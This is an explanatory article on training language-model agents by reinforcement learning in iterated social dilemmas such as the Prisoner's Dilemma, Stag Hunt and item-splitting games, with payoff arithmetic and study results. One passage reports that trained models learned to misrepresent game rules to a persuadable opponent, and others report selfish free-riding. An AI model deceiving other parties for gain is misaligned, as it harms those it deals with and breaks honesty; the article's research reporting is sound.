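# Reinforcement learning of language-model agents in social dilemmas

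## Iterated dilemmas and how a language model is trained to play them

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, yet everyone does worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate. Overfishing and arms races are examples, and the best-known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its repeated version, the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD), has long been the standard test of whether self-interested players can come to cooperate. Since 2024, several research groups have used it to train large language models. They take a model that already follows instructions, let it play many matches, and adjust its weights by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high numerical reward.

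The interest is partly practical, because companies now run language models as agents, programs that act on their own through tools and websites, and agents with different owners interact. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent case in which crawlers collecting training data competed to download code from small hosting sites and knocked some of them offline. Each operator gained by downloading, but none of them could use a site that was offline.

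The studies differ mainly in what they reward. Some reward the model with its own score, some add or substitute a reward for keeping a moral rule, some reward both players with their joint score, and some change the learning rule to account for how the other player acts and learns. The results also depend on how the game is presented to the model, who the other player is, and what reward the training code assigns to each move.

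### One round and many rounds

In each round of the IPD both players choose, at the same moment, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, and Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, use the same payoffs, with the row player's score first:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
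| **Play D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 4 and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting is one point better either way, so in a single round a player who cares only about its own score defects. Two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing its move alone.

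The same table results if each player starts with one point, and a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player three.

Repetition changes the problem because the other player can respond to earlier moves. The simplest responsive strategy is tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Comparing ways of playing against TFT requires a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much later rounds count. A point in the next round is worth γ points now, and a point two rounds away is worth γ². One can also read γ as the chance that the match continues for another round.

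The comparison that follows is arithmetic on the payoff table, not a finding of any of the studies. Take three ways of playing an endless match against TFT:

- Always cooperating earns 3 in every round, which sums to 3/(1−γ).
- Always defecting earns 4 once, and then 1 for ever after, because TFT defects from the second round on. The total is 4 + γ/(1−γ).
- Alternating, starting with a defection, earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, since TFT is always one move behind. The total is 4/(1−γ²).

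| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.17 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5.33 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 | 21.05 |

Against TFT, steady cooperation beats constant defection when 3 > 4(1−γ) + γ and beats alternation when 3(1+γ) > 4. Both conditions reduce to γ > 1/3. They match because cooperating instead of defecting lowers the current payoff by one point and raises the next round's by three, which increases the discounted return exactly when 3γ > 1. This holds in every round regardless of earlier moves, so steady cooperation is the best reply to TFT among all strategies when γ > 1/3, and steady defection is the best reply when γ < 1/3.

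The threshold depends on the payoffs. Piche and colleagues use a payoff of 5 instead of 4 for defecting on a cooperator. Cooperation then beats constant defection once γ exceeds 1/2, but beats alternation only above 2/3. They set γ to 0.9, so cooperation is still clearly the best of the three strategies.

Training matches end, however, and in the last round a player has no future payoff to protect. Over 20 undiscounted rounds against TFT, always cooperating earns 60, always defecting earns 23, and cooperating until a single defection in the last round earns 61. Piche and colleagues trained with fixed-length matches and found no difference in practice from matches of random length. More importantly, cooperation is the best reply to TFT and similar players, but against a player whose moves do not depend on the past, cooperating never earns the extra three points, and defection earns more at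 any γ. Repetition therefore makes cooperation sensible for a selfish player only if the partner reciprocates, and a learner has to discover this from experience.

### The model as a player

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To have the model play a game, researchers use the prompt to describe the two actions, the payoffs and what happened earlier, and to ask for a move. The tokens the model then produces are its action. A short program looks up both players' actions in the payoff table, assigns the rewards and writes the prompt for the next round.

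Studies differ in how much of the match history they include in the prompt. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary learners get the description of the game and the last pair of moves, which is enough to play TFT but not to retaliate for older defections. Piche and colleagues keep the earlier turns in the conversation, so their models can react to the whole match.

Wording can change how a language model plays, a problem that did not arise with small neural networks. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears often in the text that language models learn from, and a model that recognises it may simply repeat what people usually write about it. Piche and colleagues therefore remove the game's name and call the moves A and B, while Tennant and colleagues use the labels "action1" and "action2". Garcia Segura and colleagues keep the letters C and D, which are less neutral, but they also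 give the best evidence that labels matter. While looking for opponents with different starting habits, they found pairs of labels under which the model, before reinforcement learning, cooperated roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, with the payoffs unchanged.

The model can also give an illegal answer, because its vocabulary is large and only two answers are legal. Blocking every other token would prevent this, but Garcia Segura and colleagues argue that it can distort the model's probabilities in unexpected ways or slow the computation down. They instead give illegal answers a reward one point below the worst payoff in the game (−1 in the IPD) and leave the round out of the history. Tennant and colleagues use a much harsher penalty of −6, with payoffs that run from 0 to 4. Penalties are not always enough, since with the default settings of their software, Garcia Segura and colleagues saw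 some agents learn to produce a substantial number of illegal answers. They had to lower the learning rate and rescale the rewards to stop it.

### How the weights change

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Write θ for the weights, s_t for the prompt in round t, a_t for the move, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) for the probability of that move. A policy-gradient method plays a batch of games and then shifts the weights in the direction

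Σ_t A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

averaged over the games. The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make the move more likely. The factor A_t is the advantage, which is how much better the move turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. A positive advantage makes the move more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

For instance, suppose the other player cooperates this round, and the model is equally likely to play C or D. Counting only this round's payoff, C earns 3 and D earns 4. The average is 3.5, so the advantage of C is −0.5 and that of D is +0.5, and the update makes the model more likely to play D.

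In practice the average has to be estimated, and the two algorithms in these studies do this differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Tennant et al. and Garcia Segura et al. use, trains an additional output called a value function to predict the reward from the prompt. The advantage is roughly the actual result minus this prediction. PPO also keeps each update small by removing the incentive to push the ratio of a move's new probability to its old one beyond a set margin.

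When people apply PPO to language models, they usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the original model. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source library TRL, describes the penalty as an additional reward signal that stops responses from straying too far from the reference model. In effect, the model maximizes its game reward minus β times the drift, where β is the weight of the penalty. This keeps the text sensible, but it also pulls play back towards whatever the original model did, including any habit of cooperating. Tennant and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues both keep TRL's adaptive version, which adjusts β during training to hold the drift near a target. Piche and colleagues set the penalty to zero in the IPD and to a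 small value in their other games.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), attributed to the DeepSeekMath paper in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, does not use a value function. Its baseline is the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt. If four responses receive rewards of 4, 4, 3 and 3, the baseline is 3.5 and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. This works well for mathematics questions, where each prompt stands alone, but poorly for repeated games. After the first round, each match has its own history and therefore its own prompt, and sampling a new group of responses at every point of every match soon takes too much compute. Piche and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole matches that share a random seed.

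All three groups train only a small number of parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds to some of them the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only these thin matrices, which together are called an adapter. The rank is their width. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, a rank of 2 means training 8,000 numbers instead of four million. Garcia Segura and colleagues use a rank of 2, Piche and colleagues 32, and Tennant and colleagues 64. Adapters are small enough that one can store many past versions of an agent and use them as opponents.

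### Who is on the other side

The model can train with a fixed strategy, a second learner or itself as its partner. These are quite different problems, even when the reward is the same.

A model trained against a fixed strategy such as TFT faces an ordinary single-agent task. The partner's rule never changes, so there is a best reply to it, which the model should approach with enough training and a suitable way of counting rewards. Tennant and colleagues train some of their models this way. The model may then learn behavior that suits that partner and few others. For example, an agent trained only against TFT has never played against a partner that always defects.

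Tennant and colleagues also train models against a second learner, and Garcia Segura and colleagues use a pair of learners as their baseline. Both players update, so the best reply keeps changing. If one model becomes more selfish, the other trains on different experience, which changes its next update.

In self-play, a single model plays both sides. The standard update does not favour cooperation, even though the two sides are identical and would both gain from it, because it adjusts the probability of each move while treating the other side's moves as fixed. Defecting against a copy of itself therefore still appears to gain the model one point. The agent may also do well against recent versions of itself and badly against older ones. When training agents to be robust, Piche and colleagues draw the opponent from a store of past versions in half of the matches.

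A naive learner optimizes its own reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, whether or not it is. Opponent shaping is learning that accounts for how one's own actions change what the other player does or learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, introduced the idea to the field, and its small agents discovered TFT in the IPD. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models in its original form.

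### Which rewards count towards which move

Suppose a model cooperates in round 7 of a match against TFT, which loses it one point in that round and gains it three in round 8. A training program can credit that move with the payoff of round 7 alone, or with everything the model earns from round 7 to the end of the match.

With round-by-round credit, the payoff lost by cooperating counts against the move that caused the loss, but the benefit is credited to whatever the model does in round 8. Defection therefore scores higher both when TFT is about to cooperate (4 against 3) and when it is about to defect (1 against 0). This is the γ = 0 row in the table above, and making the match longer does not help. A model trained on its own payoff with this kind of credit will learn to defect even against a partner that would have rewarded cooperation.

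With whole-game credit, the three points earned in round 8 count toward the move in round 7, and cooperating with tit-for-tat (TFT) earns more than defecting. Piche and colleagues use matches of ten rounds. They credit each move with the discounted sum of rewards from that round on, and give the same credit to every token the model wrote in that turn. Garcia Segura and colleagues use matches of 20 rounds and no discount.

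The standard tools make it easy to assign credit round by round. The TRL documentation describes a loop in which the model answers a query, something scores the answer, and the program updates the model on pairs of query and response. Each pair has a single number as its reward, and the pairs are not linked. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that the library's default PPO suits only contextual bandits, problems where each choice has an immediate reward and no effect on later situations, so they wrote their own version. TRL does have a discount setting, but it applies across the tokens within one response, so it does nothing when the response is a single token. In the later edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the PPO code has moved to an experimental module and still gives each completion one score.

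This probably affects how to read Tennant and colleagues. They define their rewards per time step and run TRL's PPO with its default settings, which suggests round-by-round credit, though they do not say so. They also describe defection as the equilibrium against TFT. By the arithmetic above, that is right for a player who considers only the current round but wrong for one who gives later rounds a weight of more than 1/3. If they do assign credit round by round, a selfishly rewarded model that defects against TFT has found the best reply to the problem it was given, and its defection does not show that reinforcement learning makes language models insensitive to reciprocity. This is less of a problem for their moral rewards, because a penalty for defecting against a cooperator can arrive in the same round as the defection.

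Crediting each move with the return from the rest of the game makes the estimates noisy. The return from round 1 of a ten-round match mixes the effects of twenty moves by two players, most of which have little to do with the first choice. Piche and colleagues observe that a larger discount factor γ captures long-term consequences better but also raises the variance of the updates. The value function in PPO is also harder to learn, because it has to predict long sums instead of single payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained agents on returns that spanned several consecutive matches. Some of the agents began to give illegal answers, apparently because a run of constant penalties is easier to predict than a game.

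## Training on a model's own payoff alone

The simplest reward is the model's own score in the game. Piche et al. and Garcia Segura et al. both trained pairs of language models this way, and the pairs ended up defecting on each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Most other objectives in this field are attempts to avoid that outcome.

The outcome was not obvious in advance. A small neural network starts out playing more or less at random, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about trust and fairness, and usually also to be helpful. Piche and colleagues ask whether this earlier training might keep a model cooperative. That is possible only if language models start out cooperative, and the evidence for this has become more mixed.

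### How models play before training

Early models were often more cooperative than people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a study in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at various rates. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more, and seldom retaliated against an opponent that defected only occasionally. In another comparison, of six model families, GPT-4 was an exception. Once the other player defected, it defected in every later round, even if that player went back to cooperating.

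Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, first released in 2024, look less generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game, a social dilemma for more than two players. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 and was shared equally. If all seven agents shared one pool, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, although the group gained. Each round the agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

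The study counts an agent as a free rider when it contributes five tokens or fewer. None of the four conventional models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, was ever a free rider. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment on which the game is based. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview were free riders 69% and 51% of the time. The newer o3-mini fits the pattern less well, with rates of 7%, 0% and 30% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs. The prompt named no goal, so the free riders were not following an instruction to be selfish.

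Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that the change also appears in non-reasoning models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four dilemmas, each played once. All of the recent models defected, including the two that do not reason at length, and most did so every time. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, and it also free-rode in about 80% of cases in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models. They also told every model to maximize its own points, and defection is the correct response to that request in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

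Results from repeated games are much more varied. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, among other games, against each other and against fixed strategies. The share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 57% (Gemini 3). Affonso compares these rates with an average of 37% for people in one-shot games, but the comparison is loose because repetition gives a player a selfish reason to cooperate.

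Gemini 3 Flash appears in both studies. It defected in the single rounds and cooperated in more than half of the repeated ones, as a selfish player who understands repetition would. The last round of a match is a good test of whether a player is selfish, since the other player can no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation in itself, but does not rule out that it fails to reason backwards from the end of the match.

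Some language models therefore start out cooperative in some settings, depending on the developer, the release, the stated goal and whether the game repeats. Cooperation rates change so much between releases that they are a poor guide to newer models. The training experiments used small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in repeated games. Most of these models started well above the selfish level in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so training could make them less cooperative. The experiments are weak evidence about what training would do to a recent large model, which may have a different starting point.

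### Three games with room for greed

Piche and colleagues train their models in three games of ten rounds each. One is the IPD with neutral labels. In the other two, the models divide items and have more than two possible moves. One of these games also gives them something to talk about.

In Split No-Comm the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, without communicating. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players see all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other, and the total value of all the items is the same for both. Each player states how many of each kind it wants, and a formula settles conflicting claims. If there are q items of a kind, and the players claim p_a and p_b of them, player a receives

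q · p_a / max(q, p_a + p_b).

If the players' claims add up to no more than q, each player gets what they claimed; otherwise, they share the items in proportion to their claims. The players don't have to reach an agreement, so every round ends in a payoff the models can learn from.

Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, but adds private information and conversation. The two players receive different hidden hands of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. A player who holds rock cannot tell whether the other holds paper or scissors, so the players have to exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Each player sends one message, which can say anything, and then both submit their claims to the coins at the same time. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can detect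 a lie and respond to it.

If both players claim all ten coins, the claims add up to 20, so each player gets 10 · 10/20 = 5 coins. The player with the winning hand earns 50 points and the other earns 5, an average of 27.5. If instead the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other player takes all ten coins and earns 100, an average of 50. The player with the losing hand gets nothing in that round, but each player holds the winning hand half the time on average, so both are better off over a match.

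The player with the losing hand can always gain 5 points by claiming everything, but this reduces the other player's score by 50. The next table, calculated from the rules, gives average points per round for a player who gives way when holding the losing hand and a player who always claims everything. The row player's points are listed first.

| | Other gives way | Other always claims all |
|---|---|---|
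| **Give way** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Always claim all** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed gains a player 2.5 points a round whatever the other player does, and it lowers the other player's score by 25. A selfish player facing a reciprocating partner has a much stronger reason to cooperate here than in the IPD. Giving way loses 5 points now but avoids an average loss of 25 in the next round if the partner would otherwise retaliate, so it is the better choice at any discount factor above 0.2. Piche and colleagues use 0.96 in this game.

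A score of 27.5 can come from greedy or fair play, so distinguishing them requires looking at the players' claims as well as their scores. Two players who each claim five coins get five each and earn 50 and 5, just as greedy players do. Likewise, in Split No-Comm, greedy play and an even division of everything both average 82.5, while giving each item to whoever values it more averages 127.5.

### What the training produced

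Piche and colleagues used multi-agent GRPO, their whole-match version of GRPO, to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play on all three games. They rewarded each side for its own score, and every model ended at the greedy level in every game.

In the IPD, all the models start above the greedy payoff of 1 and drift down to it. In the two dividing games, the Qwen models improve at first and for a while score better than greedy players would, but then their scores collapse. The Llama and Gemma models start with low scores in these games and go straight to the greedy level.

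The reward sizes may explain the temporary improvement, though Piche and colleagues do not give a reason for it. An extra coin is worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand as to the other. Claiming more coins with a winning hand therefore gives a much stronger learning signal than claiming more with a losing one, so a model would probably learn it earlier. At that stage, most coins go to the player who values them more, and both players do well. The improvement ends once the model also learns to claim more with a losing hand.

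The claims show that this was greed rather than even-handed division. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to bid the maximum on every kind of item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands truthfully but claimed all the coins. Under the game's rules, a message cannot change the result when the other player claims ten coins regardless of what it hears, so training gives the models no incentive to be more or less truthful. Lying helps only against a player who will act on the lie, and Piche and colleagues' models did learn to misrepresent the rules when they trained against a fixed model that could be persuaded to concede.

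Two further experiments by the same group help to locate the cause. The first changes only the reward. With the sum of both players' scores in place of each player's own, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 49.9 out of a possible 50 in Trust-and-Split. The model can evidently learn the cooperative way to play, and the algorithm can find it, so the selfish reward must be what leads it elsewhere. (Agents trained on the joint score have a different weakness, which is that selfish ones exploit them easily.)

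The second experiment tests whether self-play is the problem, since a model that plays only its latest self might get stuck in a habit that more varied opponents would break. Piche and colleagues kept the reward selfish and added their stored past versions of the model as opponents. The model still became greedy in all three runs of each game. The table gives the average points per round, and the cooperative score for Split No-Comm is again calculated from the rules.

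| | Both greedy | Both cooperative | Selfish reward, with past versions as opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 29.0 |

Garcia Segura and colleagues reached the same result in the IPD with a different set-up. They trained two separate copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO and showed each copy only the last pair of moves. After training, both players averaged a payoff of 1.00 in each of five runs, which is complete mutual defection. The result was the same when they gave one player a running count of all earlier outcomes in the match.

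They also trained pairs on the Stag Hunt. Two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare earns 3 and the other earns 0. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too. Even so, nine runs out of ten ended with both players hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses it more than half the time, so a pair that starts below that level moves away from the better outcome.

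Tennant and colleagues' selfishly rewarded model may have learned to defect because each move was credited only with the payoff from its own round. That cannot explain these results, because both groups credited each move with payoffs from later rounds too. The reward therefore included the long-run benefit of cooperation, but the models still did not learn to obtain it.

### Why a cooperative start does not help

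Whether cooperation gives a player a higher payoff than defection depends on how strongly the partner responds to the player's own moves, not on how often the partner cooperates. How strong that response must be can be calculated from the payoffs, though the calculation here is not from any of the studies. Take a partner that reacts only to the last move it saw, and let r be its probability of cooperating after a cooperation minus its probability of cooperating after a defection. Tit-for-tat (TFT) has r = 1, and a player that ignores the past has r = 0.

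With Garcia Segura and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating costs one point now. It raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by r, and the partner's cooperation is worth three points. In a long match between two players of this kind, later rounds repeat the same gain and loss in the same proportion, so cooperating raises the discounted return exactly when

3γr > 1, or r > 1/(3γ).

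With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperating earns an agent at least as much as defecting only if its partner is at least 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. With Piche and colleagues' payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, the gap has to be about 74 points when both players mostly cooperate.

The condition does not depend on how often the partner cooperates overall. For example, two copies of a model that cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 70% after its partner defects would cooperate in about 87% of rounds. But the model's r is only 0.2, so each act of cooperation with it lowers the player's return by about half a point, and training on that return makes cooperation less likely. A less forgiving model, which cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 30% after its partner defects, would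 cooperate with its copy in only 75% of rounds. Its r is 0.6, and each act of cooperation with it raises the player's return by almost 0.9 points.

Defecting against Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 is profitable because they are slow to retaliate. In the early findings, this slowness and their cooperativeness made them seem promising. If the small models in the training studies behave similarly, their first few updates will already favor defection.

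Starting with a less forgiving model might not be enough either. In this game, the gain from cooperating is the same whatever the partner did in the previous round. Whenever r is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, it is also worthwhile to cooperate straight after the partner defects, because retaliating makes the partner less likely to cooperate later. Training on a model's own payoff therefore pushes it towards forgiveness, which lowers r, and once r falls below the threshold, the same training pushes the model towards defection. Retaliation does benefit the model in the longer run, because its partner learns that defecting lowers its own payoff. But that benefit comes through the partner's later updates, and a naive learner treats the partner as fixed, so its training does not take the benefit into account.

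Mutual defection, by contrast, is stable. Two models that almost always defect hardly respond to each other, so r is close to zero and an occasional act of cooperation just loses a point. The matches also contain very little cooperation from which a model could learn to do anything else.

The calculation is a simplification, because Piche and colleagues' models see the whole match and could in principle retaliate for several rounds. Still, one result supports the calculation fairly directly. When the same group trained a selfish learner in Trust-and-Split against a fixed agent that plays roughly tit-for-tat, the learner came to cooperate. The selfish reward was unchanged, but the fixed partner could not become less responsive during training.

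Tewolde and colleagues studied selection instead of training. They simulated a population of the six models in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones, while the models themselves stay unchanged. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff in single rounds fell from 0.07 to 0.02. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Pressure towards a higher score therefore seems to preserve cooperation between language models when they already reciprocate and the pressure cannot make them reciprocate less.

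It is unclear whether a strong model would keep that ability if trained only on its own payoff. The largest models that either group trained have 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment on a much larger model or on one that reasons at length before each move. There is little reason to expect size alone to help, because the problem lies in what the update gives credit for. A reasoning model might still behave differently. If it works out from the payoffs in the prompt, in every match, that it should retaliate, training would have to change how it reasons and not just how often it picks a particular letter.

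## Moral rules written as reward functions

Training a model on its own payoff leads it to defect, so an obvious remedy is to reward it for something else. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues kept the Prisoner's Dilemma unchanged but trained the model on a reward computed from a moral rule, either in place of the points scored or added to them. This is called an intrinsic reward because it comes from the designer rather than the game.

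Tennant and colleagues offer moral rules written as reward functions as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of giving language models values. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model trains on those predictions. Tennant and colleagues object that the comparisons are expensive to collect, that the people making them may not be representative, and that nobody writes down the resulting values, which exist only in the second model's weights. By contrast, anyone can read and change a rule written in one line of code.

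### Four rewards for one game

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, the instruction-following version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used PPO for 1,000 episodes and repeated each run with five random seeds. They chose a small model because many agents in practical use will have to run on cheap devices. In some runs the model's partner was tit-for-tat (TFT), which they thought would teach reciprocity well, and in others it was a second language model that was learning at the same time. An appendix adds runs against partners that always cooperate, always defect or move at random.

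The model could earn four different rewards for a legal move:

- **Game:** its own payoff.
- **Deontological:** −3 if it defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Utilitarian:** its own payoff plus the other player's.
- **Game + Deontological:** its own payoff, minus 3 if it defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round.

Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it conforms to a norm. Here the norm is that an agent should not defect against a cooperator. Utilitarianism judges an action by its effect on everyone's welfare. An illegal answer receives a penalty of −6 under all four rewards.

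The prompt is the same for every reward. It contains the payoff table, the last pair of moves, and a question about what the model would do to achieve the highest possible score in points. This instruction agrees with the Game reward but conflicts with the moral rewards, under which the model has to learn to do something other than what it is told. That could count in the method's favour, since a moral rule is of little use if an instruction to be selfish cancels it. But the model might only learn to associate "highest score" with the first action in prompts like this one. Training in one game with one wording cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Tennant and colleagues did check that the order of the labels was not responsible. Swapping the labels for cooperating and defecting slightly changed the early part of training but not the overall course of learning.

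### What each reward favours in a single round

The next table, calculated from the payoff table, shows how much more a model earns under each reward by cooperating than by defecting. This difference indicates what each reward should teach a model that gets credit only for the current round.

| Reward | Other player cooperated last round | Other player defected last round | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
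| Game | −1 | −1 | Always defect |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 | Cooperate after cooperation, do either after defection |
| Game + Deontological | +2 | −1 | Copy the other player's last move |

With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a player one point and gives the other three, whatever the other player does in the current round. The Utilitarian reward is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 if only one player cooperates and 2 for mutual defection, so each cooperative move adds 2. If the reward instead multiplies the other player's points by a weight w, cooperation earns more than defection when 3w > 1, or w > 1/3.

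The Deontological reward does not depend on payoffs. It applies only if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and is otherwise zero whatever the model does. Adding the model's own payoff makes defection the better choice after the other player defects, so the combined reward favours tit-for-tat (TFT), even though neither part refers to retaliation or copying.

These results depend on the numbers in the table. Suppose mutual defection gave each player 2.5 instead of 1. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating with a defector would give the two players a total of 4 and defecting would give them 5, so the Utilitarian reward would favour defecting against defectors. Similarly, the penalty of 3 outweighs the single point a player gains by defecting here, but if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 7, the gain would be four points and the combined reward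 would favour exploiting anyone likely to cooperate.

The Deontological norm also has to depend on the partner's previous move, because the players move simultaneously and the model cannot know whether its partner is cooperating now. Against TFT, the penalty can therefore apply in the wrong rounds. If the model cooperated last round and TFT defected, TFT will cooperate now, and the model can exploit it without a penalty. If the model defected last round and TFT cooperated, TFT will defect now, and the reward penalizes the model for defecting in self-defense.

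### What the models learned

Against a tit-for-tat (TFT) opponent, models trained on the Game reward learned to defect and those trained on the Utilitarian reward learned to cooperate, as expected from the table. With the Deontological reward, the models almost entirely stopped defecting against a cooperator. But Tennant and colleagues note that the models also came to prefer cooperation in general, which the reward gives no incentive for. With the combined reward, the models cooperated about half the time and still avoided defecting against a cooperator.

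The cooperation rate of one half is close to what perfect learning of the combined reward would produce, even though it looks like a failure to learn either rule. When two players copy each other's last move, they cooperate forever if both cooperated in the previous round and defect forever if both defected. If only one cooperated, they take turns exploiting each other. With random opening moves, cooperation averages exactly half of the rounds, and the model never defects after its partner cooperated. This agreement is only suggestive, because runs that settled into different habits could also average one half.

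One probable cause of the Deontological models' generosity is TFT itself. The reward only requires a model to cooperate after its opponent cooperates. Suppose a model always does this and flips a coin after its opponent defects. Once it and TFT have both cooperated in the same round, neither ever defects again. From any other starting point, they reach mutual cooperation in three to five rounds on average. A model that has learned only the norm will therefore spend most of a long match cooperating with TFT. The combined reward prevents this recovery because it favours answering every defection with another.

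The other cause is that a language model uses the same weights in every situation. Prompts that follow a cooperation and prompts that follow a defection differ in only a few words, so an update that makes cooperating more likely after one will usually make it more likely after the other. Only the penalty for drifting away from the original model counteracts this. With that penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of cooperating by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gained by cooperating and β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 0.2, the default starting value in the Hugging Face library, a difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 148. When Δ is zero, the odds don't change, so the ideal Deontological learner would treat defectors just as the untrained model did. That standard is poorly defined, because changing only the labels for the moves can change how often the untrained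 model cooperates.

What the agent can learn depends on its partner's strategy. If the partner always defects, the condition for the Deontological penalty never arises after the opening, so every legal move earns zero. If the partner always cooperates, the condition holds in every round, and the combined reward would teach unconditional cooperation. A TFT partner produces both situations, but only while the learner sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects.

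The Game and Utilitarian rewards should be relatively easy to learn even when both models are learning and so keep changing. The best move under either reward is the same whatever the partner does, provided that the model gets credit only for the current round. The Deontological reward lacks this property, because a pair that drifts towards mutual defection stops producing the situations in which the penalty applies. Tennant and colleagues conclude that their models learned the intended strategies against both learning and fixed opponents.

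### Is defection an equilibrium against tit-for-tat?

Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish result to defection being a Nash equilibrium against TFT. But in the repeated game, constant defection is the learner's best reply to TFT only if the learner heavily discounts later rounds. TFT is also not a best reply to constant defection, because it cooperates in the first round and scores one point less than it would by defecting.

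The claim makes sense if each move got credit only for its own round, as the reward definitions suggest. Hugging Face's PPO trainer fits this reading. It computes advantages backwards through the tokens of a single response, starting from zero at the end, so points from round 8 can affect a move in round 7 only if the researchers add them to the score for round 7.

The results are consistent with this. If each move were credited with the rewards from the rest of the match, two of the predictions would change, as long as the discount factor is above one third.

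| Reward | Prediction with credit for one round | Prediction with credit for the rest of the match | What the models learned against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Defect | Cooperate | Defected |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperated |
| Deontological | Cooperate after cooperation | Cooperate after cooperation | Cooperated in general |
| Game + Deontological | Copy the last move, cooperating half the time | Cooperate | Cooperated about half the time |

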